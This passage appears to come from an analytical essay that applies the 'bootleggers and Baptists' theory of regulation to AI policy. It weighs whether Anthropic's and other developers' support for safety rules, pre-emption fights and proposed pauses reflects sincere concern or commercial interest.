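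Many campaigners want to go further. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. R Street mentions federal proposals to let the government seize the assets of companies believed to be building it. Yandle's bootleggers had no use for a ban on drinking. Similarly, an AI company might profit from rules about how to build advanced AI but could hardly profit from a ban on its main product.

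Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, agrees with the parts of Amodei's plan about pre-emption and lawsuits but opposes much of Anthropic's strategy. He considers the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its effort to lead the industry also encourages competitors to build superintelligence faster.

Some of the disagreement is inside the companies. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a July letter in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the government for tools to slow AI if necessary. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. These employees would probably lose money if training stopped, so they look more like Baptists than bootleggers.

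### Applying the four tests

Large developers do not pass the dependence test, because they earn money by selling AI and safety rules mostly add to their costs. They could benefit only if the rules weakened competition, an effect nobody has yet measured. A law that covers only the largest developers would be more likely to help their smaller competitors.

The companies have mostly advocated new rules. They came closer to defending existing ones in 2025, when Congress considered barring states from regulating AI without passing federal rules to replace the state ones. Amodei publicly opposed this, so Anthropic passes the advocacy test in this dispute. Leading the Future, by contrast, now campaigns for national rules that would override state laws.

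Anthropic and safety campaigners have a limited alliance. Both opposed broad pre-emption, and Anthropic helps fund Public First's side of the debate, much as bootleggers in Smith and Yandle's account sometimes fund Baptists. Because Anthropic announced its donation to the non-profit linked to Public First, officials are less likely to think the two are independent of each other. The heads of several AI companies also signed the June letter on DNA screening alongside biosecurity groups.

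There is no good evidence that this alliance has kept a rule in force. The Senate rejected the 2025 attempt at pre-emption by 99 votes to 1, and one company's campaign can't explain so wide a margin. Sacks already thinks people exaggerate the danger, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he said the fears were "becoming a panic". But the federal rules that Amodei wants don't exist yet, so nobody can test whether their supporters would keep them in force if officials came to agree with Sacks.

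### What remains unknown about motive

A developer may want regulation because being careful alone would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Thomas quotes Anthropic as explaining that it dropped an earlier safety guarantee because unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Suppose delaying a model for three months of extra tests costs a developer $3 billion if its competitors release theirs on time, but $500 million if everyone waits. If the developer thinks the tests are worth $1 billion, it will not delay alone, but it will support a law that makes everyone delay. It could be sincere about the danger and still be acting in its own interest.

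Some of Anthropic's actions are consistent with this. Amodei said the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. These steps presumably cost it money, which makes them better evidence of concern than an essay. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. He concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and that outside monitoring has little force without serious government penalties. Amodei partly accepts the last point in his November plan, where he asks for a law.

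Sacks would rather rely on lawsuits over harmful products than on a government approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants both regulation and lawsuits. They disagree about how to prevent harm, and would still disagree even if everyone knew exactly why Amodei had made his proposal.

Private lobbying would be better evidence of companies' motives than public statements. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass an AI bill, so the companies may soon have to be more specific about the rules they want. If Anthropic fought to keep a low computing threshold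 after legislators offered to exempt small companies, that would be much better evidence for Sacks's charge than anything in Amodei's essays.
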